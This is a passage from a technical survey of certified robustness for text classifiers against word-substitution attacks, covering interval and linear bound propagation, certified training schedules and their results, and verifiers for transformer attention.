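Here φ_pre(w) is a fixed, pre-trained word vector and g is a linear transformation that the network learns along with its other weights. Without this layer, or with the box drawn before it, a convolutional network reached at most 52.2% certified accuracy on the development set of film reviews. With it, the network reached 72.5% on a sample of that set. Certified training shrinks the boxes through this layer. For 78.2% of words with neighbours, the boxes were narrower relative to the spread of the whole vocabulary than those around the pre-trained vectors, compared with 54.5% after ordinary training.

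This remedy works only while the network processes each word separately. Once a layer has combined several words, bounding the exact results would require computing them for every combination of substitutes.

### The training objective

The same rules give an upper limit U on the loss over the whole perturbation set. Certified training minimizes a mixture of this limit and the ordinary loss L on the original text:

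min over θ of the sum over (x, y) of [ (1 − κ) · L(x, y) + κ · U(x, y) ]

The number κ, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of the guarantee. Unlike the loss in adversarial training, U is never lower than the true worst-case loss, so a small enough U proves that no permitted sentence changes the label.

In the one-word example, the standard loss for two labels is ln(1 + e^(−score)), which is 0.47 at the true score of 0.5 and 0.97 at the lower limit of −0.5. With κ at 0.8, the value Jia and colleagues used for film reviews, the training loss is 0.2 × 0.47 + 0.8 × 0.97 = 0.87. Most of this loss comes from a corner of the box that no attacker can reach. Training can lower the loss by raising the score of both words or by rearranging the vectors so that the box fits them better.

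Large boxes make the early stages of training difficult, so the boxes start small. A factor ε shrinks each side towards the original word's vector:

ℓᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ε(φ(xᵢ)ⱼ − ℓᵢⱼ)

uᵢⱼ ← φ(xᵢ)ⱼ + ε(uᵢⱼ − φ(xᵢ)ⱼ)

At ε = 0 the box is a single point and training is ordinary. For the convolutional network, ε rose steadily to 1 over 40 passes through the training data while κ rose from 0 to 0.8, and both then stayed fixed for the rest of training. If the original word in the example is (1, 2), the lower limit on the score is 0.5 − ε, so the proof holds until ε reaches 0.5.

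Jia and colleagues tested both parts of the schedule on 1,000 reviews from the development set. The table gives certified accuracy.

| Network | ε and κ both rise | Only κ rises | Only ε rises | Both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words (averages the word vectors) | 68.8% | 46.6% | 69.8% | 66.3% |
| Convolutional | 72.5% | 67.6% | 74.5% | 65.3% |
| Recurrent (LSTM) | 62.5% | 43.7% | 63.0% | 62.0% |

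Widening the boxes gradually helped every network, but by only one point for the recurrent network when κ was fixed. When the boxes were widened gradually, raising κ gradually as well was slightly worse than using its full value from the start.

### Results on reviews and sentence pairs

Jia and colleagues evaluated five small networks on 1,000 IMDB reviews and all 9,824 SNLI test examples. The attack was a genetic search that ran for 40 rounds with a population of 60 sentences, and on SNLI it could change only the second sentence of each pair. Each table cell gives adversarial accuracy followed by certified accuracy.

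| Task and network | Standard training | Randomly reworded copies added | Certified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB, bag of words | 9.6% / 0.8% | 34.6% / 3.5% | 70.5% / 68.9% |
| IMDB, convolutional | 7.9% / 0.1% | 35.2% / 0.3% | 75.0% / 74.2% |
| IMDB, recurrent | 6.9% / 0.0% | 33.0% / 0.0% | 64.7% / 63.0% |
| SNLI, bag of words | 40.5% / 2.3% | 68.5% / 7.7% | 75.0% / 72.7% |
| SNLI, attention | 40.3% / 1.4% | 70.8% / 1.4% | 73.7% / 72.4% |

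The online listing for Jia and colleagues' paper gives the adversarial accuracies of the two uncertified methods on IMDB as 12% and 41%, but neither matches the paper's results.

With certified training, the gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is 0.8 to 2.3 points across all five networks. On SNLI, the attention network trained on reworded copies of the training examples scored 70.8% under attack, almost as high as the 73.7% of the network with certified training. But its robust accuracy could be anywhere from 1.4% to 70.8%, while that of the certified network is between 72.4% and 73.7%. Certified training can therefore work with attention, at least in a small network that uses it once to compare two short sentences.

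The recurrent network did worst on IMDB. It processes a review word by word, so the ranges pass through a long chain of calculations and can widen at each step. Jia and colleagues invented a task to test whether such a network can keep a guarantee over many steps at all. The network had to detect whether the first and last words of a sequence were the same, while an attacker could replace every word in between with any word in the vocabulary. It reached 100% certified accuracy on 1,000 test sequences, but the training sequences had at most ten words, and training failed unless it began with many passes that used only the ordinary loss.

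Certified training also changed the kind of errors that remained. When the genetic attack fooled the certified convolutional network, it did so by changing only a couple of words. Most of the reviews on which the attack succeeded were already difficult for the network, which had been more than 70% confident in the correct label for only 14% of them. For the network with standard training, the figure was 92%.

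### What the guarantee costs

Compared with standard training, certified training lowered the convolutional network's accuracy on unaltered IMDB reviews from 89% to 81% and the bag-of-words network's accuracy on SNLI from 83% to 79%. Each pass through the training data also took two to four times as long.

The certified network classified only 86% of its training reviews correctly, less than the ordinary network achieved on unseen reviews, so overfitting does not explain the loss of clean accuracy. Jia and colleagues made the network deeper and wider, but it still fitted the training data poorly. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, so from 74.2% it could rise only about seven points unless clean accuracy also improved.

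Changing κ shifts the balance between clean and certified accuracy, so Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) argue in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that comparing methods at a single setting is misleading. They used an automated search to find the best combinations of clean and certified accuracy that each method could reach on images. They found that many published settings were poorly tuned and that recent progress was smaller than the original papers had suggested. The best methods for images still rely on IBP.

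### Why training tightens the ranges

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, explain both the success of the method and its cost by studying networks that consist only of linear layers. If every input can move by ε, the outputs can really move by

|W_L ⋯ W₂W₁| ε

where W₁ to W_L are the tables of weights in the layers and the bars remove minus signs. IBP removes the minus signs from each layer separately and gets

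|W_L| ⋯ |W₂| |W₁| ε

Tightness is the true width divided by the IBP width, so it is 1 when IBP is exact. A network might copy its input x into two hidden numbers, a and b, and output 3a − 2b. The output always equals x, so it changes by at most ε when x does, but IBP adds 3ε and 2ε to get 5ε. The tightness is 0.2 because IBP cannot account for the partial cancellation between the two paths through the network.

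IBP is exact for a two-layer linear network only if all the paths from a given input to a given output have the same sign. Under this condition, the developer of a network with d inputs and d outputs can generally choose the signs of only 2d − 1 of the d² combined effects of an input on an output. With 100 inputs and 100 outputs, that is 199 signs out of 10,000. A network that has to avoid cancellation between paths cannot represent many useful patterns, which is consistent with both the lower clean accuracy and the poor fit to the training data.

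Random initial weights produce a lot of cancellation. With a hidden layer of 500 units, the expected tightness of a two-layer network is about 0.056, and it falls exponentially as layers are added. Certified training pushes the weights towards less cancellation, because this lowers U even when the network's actual outputs stay the same. In adversarial training, reducing cancellation without changing the outputs does not lower the loss. Mao and colleagues measured the difference between the two methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using a four-layer network and two limits on how far an attacker could change each pixel.

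| Training | Tightness, small changes | Clean accuracy | Tightness, larger changes | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial | 0.001 | 81.2% | 0.007 | 69.3% |
| IBP | 0.803 | 63.0% | 0.977 | 42.2% |

Proof methods with tighter bounds usually give worse results in training, because they make the loss harder to minimize. SABR, a more successful variation, passes only a small part of the box around a point found by an attack through the network. Its training loss is not a true upper limit on the worst-case loss, so the developer needs a separate, slower proof method afterwards. For the smaller pixel changes, SABR raised clean accuracy from 63.0% to 75.6% and certified accuracy from 51.3% to 57.7%, with a tightness of only 0.182. IBP training therefore seems to restrict the network more than robustness requires.

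Depth limits certified training with interval bounds. When Mao and colleagues trained networks with 3 to 13 layers, certified accuracy on the training images peaked at seven layers and then fell, while widening the layers continued to help a little. Huang and colleagues expected their bounds to loosen in deeper text classifiers, and used only networks with a single convolutional layer.

### When the attacker may replace only a few words

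Jia and colleagues' box allows every word to change at once. If the attacker may make at most δ changes, a box of this kind covers far too much. Huang and colleagues use a tighter shape. Write x for the vectors of the original sentence and p₁, p₂, … for the sentences that differ from it by one change. The corners of the shape are x itself and the points

x + δ(pₘ − x)

Each of these lies δ times as far from the original as a real one-change sentence. A sentence with δ changes is the average of δ such corners, since

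x + Σ(pₖ − x) = (1/δ) Σ [ x + δ(pₖ − x) ]

with both sums over the δ changes. The shape therefore contains every sentence the attacker can make. IBP passes each corner through the first layer and takes the lowest and highest results, then continues with ordinary ranges. In the one-word example, the corners are the two words themselves, both score 0.5, and the proof succeeds. With a larger δ, though, the stretched corners lie well beyond any real word.

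Huang and colleagues ran their exhaustive check on the certified networks too. The attacker could make up to three changes to film-review sentences and two to AG News texts. The bound had a final weight of 0.75 in training.

| Data and changes | Training | Clean accuracy | Adversarial accuracy | Exact robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, typos | Adversarial | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
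| | Certified | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| Film reviews, synonyms | Adversarial | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | Certified | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | Adversarial | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
| | Certified | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

For typos in film reviews, a tester who looked only at adversarial accuracy would choose the adversarially trained network, although its true robust accuracy is 47 points lower than that of the network with certified training. For synonyms, the perturbation sets are much smaller, and certified training gains only 1.9 points of robust accuracy while losing 3.3 points of clean accuracy. Certified training is most valuable when the attacker has too many options for adversarial training to cover.

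### Better word vectors

The width of the first box depends on how close together the synonyms are. Huang and colleagues replaced ordinary word vectors with counter-fitted ones, and the number of examples that IBP could certify rose by up to 33.2%, even for a network with standard training. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness-Aware Word Embedding Improves Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, train the vectors for this purpose. For each word w, they minimize

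D(w) − (average over random words v of min(d(w, v), α)) + α

D(w) is the sum, over all coordinates, of the largest difference between w and any of its synonyms in that coordinate. Minimizing it shrinks the box. The second term pushes w away from randomly chosen words until their distance d from w reaches α, because pulling synonyms together could otherwise draw "good" towards "bad" through a chain of intermediate words.

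The table gives certified accuracy for a convolutional network somewhat larger than Jia and colleagues', with substitution sets based on theirs.

| Training | IMDB | Yelp | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 76.73% | 88.72% | 69.15% |
| New vectors, then one pass of standard training | 72.37% | 89.51% | 66.86% |
| New vectors with IBP | 84.78% | 93.66% | 76.95% |

With the new vectors, a single pass of standard training nearly matched IBP training on IMDB. Further standard training lowered certified accuracy, presumably because the ordinary loss doesn't keep the later layers' ranges narrow. The best IMDB result is well above the 69.20% and 75.25% that Wang and colleagues list for two certified classifiers built on BERT.

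Part of the improvement may come from words that the attacker cannot change. Jia and colleagues deleted every word outside the 50,000-word vocabulary of the counter-fitted vectors. These words have no substitutes, so a network could be certified by relying on them. Wang and colleagues kept many of them, because deleting them all would have left some short Yelp texts empty. When they deleted these words from IMDB, their best result fell to 82.40% and plain IBP fell to 76.16%, still an improvement of about six points. Even after deletion, a network can still rely on words the attacker cannot change, because almost half of the remaining vocabulary has no neighbours to substitute.

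Under the genetic attack, the best network scored 86.10% on IMDB, 1.3 points above its certified accuracy. Plain IBP scored 74.90%, below its certified accuracy, which would be impossible if both were measured on the same reviews. The attack used a random sample of 1,000 reviews, so these gaps are approximate.

The new vectors also helped against substitutions missing from training. Wang and colleagues trained on part of each word's synonym list and certified against the full list. As they shortened the training list, certified accuracy fell quickly for plain IBP but stayed fairly stable for the new vectors with standard training.

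### Bounding slopes instead of ranges

Bouri and Saoud penalize how fast a network's outputs can change, which leads to a different kind of certificate. If Mᵢⱼ is an upper limit on the slope of output i with respect to input j, then moving the inputs by δ changes that output by at most Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ|. In the one-word example, both slopes are 1 and both coordinates move by 1, so the lower limit on the score is 0.5 − 2 = −1.5, which is looser than the −0.5 that IBP gives.

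Bouri and colleagues later added a limit T on the curvature, which measures how fast the slopes themselves change, and present the result as a tighter certificate. Their formula allows output i to change by

Σⱼ Mᵢⱼ|δⱼ| + ½ Σⱼₖ Tᵢⱼₖ|δⱼ||δₖ|

But M already bounds the slope at every point the inputs can reach, so the first sum is a valid bound by itself and adding the second can only make it larger. The curvature term would help only if the formula used the actual slope at the original input instead of M. Penalizing curvature in training may still make a recurrent or convolutional network harder to attack.

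## Why bounds grow loose inside a transformer

Interval bounds are looser after ordinary fine-tuning than after certified training. BERT also mixes information between words in each of its twelve layers, so errors in the bounds compound from layer to layer. Researchers have designed tighter bounds for transformers but have tested them only on models much smaller than BERT or on single parts of a large model.

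### One altered word in one layer

Suppose that an attacker may replace one word, so its vector can lie anywhere in a small region. Each attention head multiplies the vector at every position by three tables of weights. This gives three shorter vectors per position: the query, the key and the value. The score that position i gives to position j combines the numbers q in i's query with the numbers k in j's key:

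s = (q₁k₁ + q₂k₂ + … + q_d k_d) / √d

Softmax turns these scores into weights, and the head's output at position i is the weighted average of the values.

The first large error comes from bounding the products of queries and keys. At the altered position, the query and the key come from the same word, so their numbers change together. In the simplest case, a number x in the query always equals the matching number y in the key, and both lie between −1 and 1. Their product is x², which lies between 0 and 1. The interval rule multiplies the ends of the two ranges, as if x could be −1 while y is 1, and gives a range of −1 to 1. A head in BERT adds 64 products and divides the sum by 8. If all 64 behaved like this one, the true score would lie between 0 and 8, but the computed range would be −8 to 8.

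Softmax magnifies the error because it uses exponentials. If each score can vary over a range of width Δ, a position's weight can differ by a factor of up to e^Δ from its value when every score is at the middle of its range. A width of 8 allows a factor of about 3,000, and a width of 16 allows almost nine million. Weights cannot exceed 1, so such ranges allow almost any weight between 0 and 1.

The weighted average then multiplies two uncertain numbers again, a weight and a value. For example, an attention head might read two positions. The first always has a score of 0 and a value of 0. The second holds either word A, with a score of 0 and a value of 1, or word B, with a score of 1 and a value of 0.6. Word A gets a weight of 0.5, so the output is 0.5. Word B gets a weight of 0.73, so the output is 0.44. The interval upper bound is 0.73 because it combines B's weight with A's value, although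 no actual input has both.

Layer normalization adds a further error. It subtracts the average μ of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their spread σ:

σ = √( (1/d) Σ (xᵢ − μ)² + a small constant )

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) explain in *Robustness Verification for Transformers* why this division is hard to bound. If the range of xᵢ − μ includes zero, the lower bound on its square is zero. When this happens for many of the numbers, the calculation allows all of these differences to be zero at once. The lower bound on σ then becomes very small, which makes the upper bound on the normalized numbers very large.

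Altering one word also makes every other position uncertain. Huang, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* that all positions attend to the altered word in the first layer, so every vector varies from the second layer onwards. In a 20-word sentence, each head computes 400 attention scores. In the first layer, 39 of them involve the altered word, but in the second layer all 400 are uncertain, and both the query and the key vary in each.

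### Linear bound propagation

Linear bound propagation replaces the fixed ends of each range with linear functions of the input, so terms containing the input can cancel. In the earlier example, where a network subtracts 5x − 1 from 5x, the 5x terms cancel and leave exactly 1.

Curved functions need a straight line above and another below. For the exponential, the line through the two ends of the range lies above the curve, and a tangent lies below it. Products need flat planes instead of lines. If x lies between l_x and u_x, and y between l_y and u_y, Shi and colleagues use

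l_y x + l_x y − l_x l_y ≤ xy ≤ u_y x + l_x y − l_x u_y

The lower bound holds because x − l_x and y − l_y are both nonnegative, so their product is too. Expanding that product and rearranging gives the left-hand side. The upper bound follows in the same way from (x − l_x)(u_y − y) ≥ 0. Shi and colleagues prove that no other valid planes lie closer to xy on average over the rectangle.

Suppose again that x = y, but over the narrow range from 0.9 to 1.1, and that a later step subtracts 2x from the product xy.

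| Method | Lowest result | Highest result | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| True range of x² − 2x | −1.00 | −0.99 | 0.01 |
| Linear bounds | −1.03 | −0.99 | 0.04 |
| Interval bounds | −1.39 | −0.59 | 0.80 |

If x could move only a tenth as far from 1, the interval range would be ten times narrower, but the linear range would be a hundred times narrower. Linear bounds are therefore very effective for small changes, but they can be worse than intervals for large ones. When x = y lies between −1 and 1, the lower plane becomes −2x − 1, which falls to −3 at x = 1, whereas the interval rule gives −1. Each layer widens the ranges, so linear bounds work badly in later layers.

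At the output, the verifier has a linear lower bound on the correct label's score minus the wrong label's score. If the word's vector can move a distance ε in any direction, the minimum of this bound is its value at the original word minus ε times the length of the bound's coefficient vector. If the minimum is positive, the verifier has certified that no such move changes the label. The verifier searches for the largest ε it can certify. In this section, "radius" always means a distance of this kind, not a number of words.

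A verifier can compute the linear functions forwards, layer by layer, or backwards, by substituting each layer's bounds into those of the layer after it until it reaches the input. Working backwards gives tighter bounds because more terms cancel, but in attention the verifier must handle every pair of positions. Shi and colleagues work forwards through attention and backwards through everything else. On a reduced model for Yelp reviews, their mixed method certified an average radius of 0.946 in 26 seconds. Working only backwards certified 0.947 in 140 seconds, and only forwards 0.599 in 12 seconds.

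### From one layer to three

For their main experiments, Shi and colleagues trained transformers with one, two and three layers from scratch on Yelp reviews. The models used vectors of 256 numbers, compared with BERT's 768, and had four attention heads in each layer. The researchers tested them on ten correctly classified texts of at most 32 words, altering one position at a time and averaging the results over the positions.

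They also needed an upper limit on the true safe radius, so for each position they tried every word in the vocabulary and took the distance to the nearest one that changed the label.

| Layers | Clean accuracy | Upper limit | Linear bounds | Share of upper limit | Interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.5% | 1.005 | 0.483 | 48% | 0.00031 |
| 2 | 91.5% | 1.103 | 0.149 | 14% | 0.00000022 |
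| 3 | 91.6% | 1.090 | 0.072 | 7% | 0.00000000071 |

With three layers, the radius from linear bounds was about a hundred million times the radius from interval bounds, but it covered only 7% of the distance to the nearest harmful word. On SST's film-review sentences, the three-layer radius covered 29% of that distance. When two positions could change at once, in Yelp texts of at most 16 words, the average certified radius fell from 0.290 with one layer to 0.035 with three.

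Even these results depend on simplifying layer normalization. Shi and colleagues removed its division by σ, which barely changed accuracy. With the standard version, linear bounds certified a radius of 0.019 for the one-layer model, while the upper limit was 15.4. The two versions produce vectors on different scales, so the certified radius is more informative as a share of the upper limit. For one layer, that share was 48% without the division but only about 0.1% with it. For two layers, it was 14% without the division and less than 0.02% with it.

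Shi and colleagues left out BERT and other large pre-trained models because the methods of the time could not verify them tightly. A developer also cannot simply delete the division from a pre-trained BERT, because all the other weights were trained with it in place. Depth alone would also be a serious obstacle. Going from two layers to three roughly halved the certified radius. If each further layer halved it again, a twelve-layer model would have a radius of about 0.00014. This extrapolation is rough, but a region that small would be very unlikely to contain another word's vector.

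### Later verifiers

Bonaert and colleagues followed in 2021 with DeepT, which uses zonotopes. A zonotope expresses each uncertain number as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. If x = 2 + e and y = 1 + e, where e is one of these unknowns, then x − y is exactly 1. Multiplying x by y produces e², which needs a new unknown. These unknowns accumulate, so DeepT regularly reduces their number to limit computing time.

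Later papers disagree about how DeepT compares with linear bounds. Huang, Wei and colleagues describe it as faster but no better at certifying, whereas *GaLileo* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes it as more precise but slower. They may be comparing it with different methods, since Huang, Wei and colleagues refer to backward propagation and *GaLileo* refers to the mixed method, which is faster than working backwards throughout.

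Shi and colleagues split softmax into exponentials, a sum, a reciprocal and a product, and bound each step separately. In GaLileo, Zhang and colleagues improve on this by bounding the whole function at once. Because an attention weight rises with its own score and falls as any other score rises, they can choose the slope for each score separately. They need to consider 2n cases for n words, while a direct extension of earlier methods would need up to 3ⁿ. GaLileo certified radii up to 3.24 times as large as the mixed method did, in similar time. It also certified changes to three or more words at once, though it still relied on the simplified layer normalization.

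Other researchers improved the planes for products. There is a second lower plane that is just as close to xy on average:

u_y x + u_x y − u_x u_y ≤ xy

Any mixture of the two lower planes is also a valid lower bound, and likewise for the upper planes. When x = y and both range from −1 to 1, the two lower planes are −2x − 1 and 2x − 1. Each falls to −3 at one end of the range, but an equal mixture is −1 everywhere. The true minimum of xy is 0, so even the best mixture is too low by 1.

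Huang, Wei and colleagues use gradient descent to adjust the mixture for every product so that the final bound improves as much as possible. They tested models with up to three layers, again trained from scratch. On Yelp, the average certified radius rose from 0.307 to 0.323 with one layer and from 0.130 to 0.142 with three. The new method beat the baseline in more than 85% of cases, but only by a small margin. These radii are not comparable with those of Shi and colleagues, because the trained models and test texts differ. Checking one radius for a three-layer model took up to 100 seconds, against at most 21 for the baseline, and finding the largest certifiable radius took about 15 such checks.

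In May 2026, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, arrived at the same mixtures by another route. The tightest upper bound on a product is the lower of its two upper planes, U₁ and U₂, at each point. This bound has a fold in it, which ReLU can express:

min(U₁, U₂) = U₁ − ReLU(U₁ − U₂)

Carrying the folds through the network would make the number of planes grow exponentially. But verifiers for simpler networks have good ways to replace ReLU with a straight line, and each choice of line produces one of the mixtures. A fast version of the method uses a rule to pick one of the two planes, and a slower version searches for the best mixture.

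Liu and colleagues tested ten models with 140 tasks each. With one layer, the gain over Shi and colleagues' method was small or absent. With six layers, the rule made the certified radius up to 1.8 times as large, and the search made it up to 3.6 times as large. On TinyBERT, a compact model with four layers, the search made it up to about 2.7 times as large. The table gives the average time per task on SST.

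| Model | Shi and colleagues' method | With the rule | With the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 0.06 s | 0.09 s | 5.8 s |
| 3 layers | 1.05 s | 1.76 s | 102 s |
| 6 layers | 11.4 s | 12.6 s | 974 s |
| TinyBERT (4 layers) | 4.3 s | 5.3 s | 281 s |

Testing on TinyBERT brings these methods closer to the models that developers use, but the test is less informative about pre-trained models than readers might expect from the name. This TinyBERT classified 80.9% of the SST sentences correctly, while the ordinary transformers in the same experiments reached 82.3% to 83.2%, so it seems to have gained little, if anything, from pre-training.

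Better software can reduce verification time without changing the bounds. *Faith* (Feng, Tang and colleagues, 2022) reorganized the calculations for graphics cards and made verification 2.1 to 3.4 times as fast.

A larger radius also does not guarantee higher certified accuracy against word substitutions. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a ball around a word's vector may contain few meaningful words. If the nearest synonym lies outside the certified radius, the certificate covers no substitutions.

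### One attention head, solved exactly

A researcher needs to know the true worst case to tell a loose bound from a fragile model. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (Ataei, 2026) gives a method for computing it for one attention head when the attacker chooses from a list of words at each position.

The calculation covers the head's output at one position, measured along one chosen direction. Write s_j for the score of position j and h_j for its value along that direction. The output is

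Σ e^(s_j) h_j / Σ e^(s_j)

The output exceeds some number λ exactly when

Σ e^(s_j) (h_j − λ) > 0

If the word supplying the query stays fixed, each term in the second sum depends on only one word. The verifier can therefore pick the best substitute for each position separately, add up the results, and look for the λ at which the total is zero. That λ is the highest output any combination of substitutes can produce.

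In the example with words A and B, suppose λ = 0.5. The first position contributes −0.5. Word A contributes 0.5 and word B contributes about 0.27, so the largest total is zero. The true maximum is therefore 0.5, while interval bounds give 0.73.

If the query word also has substitutes, the verifier repeats the calculation for each one. A review with 33 replaceable words and nine choices for each has more than 10³¹ versions, but Ataei's method needs only about 2,600 query-key pairs to find the exact worst case for one head at one position.

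This does not yield a certificate for BERT. The heads in a layer take the same words as input, but the worst substitutes for one head may not be the worst for another. From the second layer on, the vector at each position depends on the whole sentence, so it could have 10³¹ possible values. The problem becomes hard when a verifier has to replace those values with a continuous region.

Ataei proves that finding the worst case is NP-hard when a query and a key both vary within boxes, even with only two words. The proof encodes the known hard problem of dividing a network's points into two groups so that as many links as possible run between them. Once a score can vary by a little more than 1, no efficient method can always approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's full range, unless P = NP. The difficulty comes from multiplying a varying query by a varying key, not from softmax.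 If the scores themselves vary within a box and the values are fixed, sorting the values is enough to find the worst case.

These results concern worst-case attention heads and box-shaped regions. They do not show that a trained model's heads are among the hard cases, and the question remains largely open for ball-shaped regions.

### How loose linear bounds are on GPT-2

Ataei also built a certificate for continuous regions. It treats products, such as a weight times a value, as extra unknowns and requires them all to be consistent with one another. Its error provably shrinks with the square of the distance the vectors may move, so halving the distance cuts the error to about a quarter.

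The test used all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, which matches standard BERT in its number of layers, heads per layer and vector size. The inputs were balls around the vectors each head reads, with a radius set as a percentage of each vector's length. The table shows how far each method overestimated the highest output, as a percentage of the output's actual range. All figures are medians for a head reading five positions. CROWN is a widely used form of linear bound propagation.

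| Query | Radius | Interval bounds | CROWN | Ataei's certificate | CROWN's error relative to the certificate's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0.2% | 570% | 2.0% | 0.39% | 4.4 times |
| Fixed | 2% | 1,680% | 25.5% | 4.8% | 4.7 times |
| Varying | 0.1% | 720% | 8.3% | 0.93% | 7.8 times |
| Varying | 1% | 1,920% | 217% | 9.8% | 22.2 times |

Ataei reports that the certificate is typically 4 to 20 times tighter than linear bounds. This ratio compares the two methods' errors rather than the bounds themselves. Ataei measured the errors against the exact worst case when the query was fixed, and against the highest output a search found when it varied. The true errors for a varying query may therefore be slightly smaller than the table shows.

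The certificate's tighter bounds took 10 to 22 seconds per case to compute, compared with 0.01 to 0.02 seconds for CROWN. For a head attending to 13 positions, solving the main optimization problem with a varying query took more than six minutes. That time covers only one head, position and direction, and Ataei leaves certification through several layers to future work.

Linear bounds are loose partly because they treat each operation separately. Suppose d numbers can together move a distance of at most ρ. The squares of their changes then sum to at most ρ². But any single number could move the whole distance, so a method that bounds each square separately gets ρ² for each and dρ² in total. The variance in layer normalization involves a sum of this kind. For vectors of 768 numbers, Ataei calculates that separate bounds overestimate the curved part of the variance by a factor of 767.

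Choosing better lines does not remove this error within a single head. Ataei optimized CROWN's slopes for up to 500 steps, and the typical ratio to the certificate's error changed by less than 0.1%. Liu and colleagues did see gains from optimizing their planes, but these were negligible with one layer and largest with six. Better planes probably help mainly by giving later layers narrower ranges to start from.

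The error is much larger across a whole layer. Ataei took pairs of consecutive layers in GPT-2 and measured how the curved part of the first layer's response could affect a head in the second. The theory predicts that bounding each operation separately overestimates this effect by a median factor of 140. At the smaller radii tested, CROWN's bounds were a further 1.3 to 2.3 times as high.

### Whether the method or the model is at fault

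For small transformers, most of the growth in looseness comes from the method. As Shi and colleagues added layers, the certified radius fell to about a seventh of its starting value, but the distance to the nearest harmful word stayed close to 1, so the deeper models were no easier to fool with real words. The true safe radius is uncertain, because a harmful point that matches no word could lie closer. However, Liu and colleagues later certified up to 3.6 times the radius on the same six-layer models, so at least that part of the shortfall was due to the older bounds. Ataei's results with a fixed query are more conclusive, because the exact worst case is known and the entire error comes from the method.

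The model itself also loosens the bounds, because its attention scores are very sensitive to small changes. When vectors in GPT-2 could move by 1% of their length, Ataei's bounds allowed the most uncertain attention weight in a typical head to vary by a factor of about 14. Replacing a word would probably move its vector much further. A model with less sensitive attention would be easier to certify even with the same verifier, and Ataei suggests training for this directly.

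None of these experiments measured how much of the gap for a fine-tuned BERT comes from loose bounds. Under the same substitution rules, even a perfect verifier could certify at most the tenth of correctly classified IMDB reviews that survived Yang and colleagues' strongest attack.

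## Training pre-trained transformers for tighter certificates

Better bounds have not yet certified BERT, but a developer could also train BERT until simple bounds become tight. In the nearest success, *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020) trained a one-layer transformer, without pre-training, to classify sentiment. Its certified accuracy came within about a percentage point of its clean accuracy. Researchers have measured some of the obstacles to doing the same with BERT, but have only arguments for the others.

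### A certified transformer with one layer

Earlier researchers had derived linear bounds by hand for each network design. Xu and colleagues wrote auto_LiRPA, which derives them automatically for almost any network, and used it to train two classifiers on SST-2's film-review sentences. One was a transformer with a single layer, four attention heads and 64 numbers per position. The other was a one-layer recurrent network (a bidirectional LSTM). Both read at most 32 words. As in Shi and colleagues' main experiments, the transformer's layer normalization did not divide by the standard deviation.

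The substitution sets followed Jia and colleagues' rules, but the attacker could replace at most δ words, with δ ranging from one to six. Linear bounds can use this limit. Once the verifier has worked back to the input, the lower bound on the margin (the correct label's score minus the wrong label's) is a constant plus one term per word. The verifier finds the most damaging substitute at each position and subtracts only the δ largest drops. Suppose the bound is 1.0 for the original sentence and the three worst substitutes lower it by 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The bound is then 0.5 after one replacement, 0.1 after two and −0.2 after three, so the certificate covers two replacements but not three.

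For this transformer, interval bounds cannot use the limit on how many words change. Huang and colleagues designed their stretched shape for networks whose first layer combines neighbouring words. Xu and colleagues point out that when the first layer handles each word separately, that shape is looser than a box that lets every word change, so they used the box.

The worst-case loss is again ln(1 + e^(−m)), where m is a proved lower limit on the margin. Over the first ten passes through the data, the allowed changes grow gradually, as in Jia and colleagues' training, and m is a mixture of two bounds:

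m = β · m_linear + (1 − β) · m_interval

An average of two valid lower bounds is also a valid lower bound. The weight on the linear bounds, β, falls from 1 to 0, so training begins with these tighter bounds and uses only interval bounds for the last 15 passes. To save time, the linear method also uses intervals to bound the values inside the network, then works backwards from the output with linear functions.

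The table gives clean accuracy and then certified accuracy for each number of replaced words.

| Network and training | Proof | Clean | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, standard | Interval | 82.0% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
| Transformer, standard | Linear | 82.0% | 65.0% | 51.2% | 44.5% | 41.3% | 39.2% | 38.7% |
| Transformer, interval bounds throughout | Interval | 78.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |
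| Transformer, linear then interval | Linear | 78.5% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% | 77.4% |
| Transformer, linear throughout, one word | Linear | 79.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% | 75.1% | 74.5% | 74.1% | 73.9% |
| LSTM, standard | Linear | 84.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LSTM, linear then interval | Linear | 79.4% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% | 76.6% |

Xu and colleagues did not attack these classifiers, but adversarial accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy. The gap between adversarial and certified accuracy is therefore at most 1.1 points for the transformer trained first with linear bounds and then with interval bounds, even with six word replacements. After standard training, the gap could be as wide as 43.3 points. Certified training lowered clean accuracy by 3.5 points. Certified accuracy stays flat as the attacker gains more replacements because the last 15 training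 passes already prepared the network for changes to every word.

Starting with linear bounds and then switching to interval bounds raised the transformer's certified accuracy by 0.8 points over interval bounds alone, more than the usual variation between training runs. The LSTM gained 0.4 points, well within that variation. When Xu and colleagues trained a transformer for one replacement with linear bounds throughout, its certified accuracy at six replacements was 73.9%, compared with 77.1% for a similar transformer that switched.

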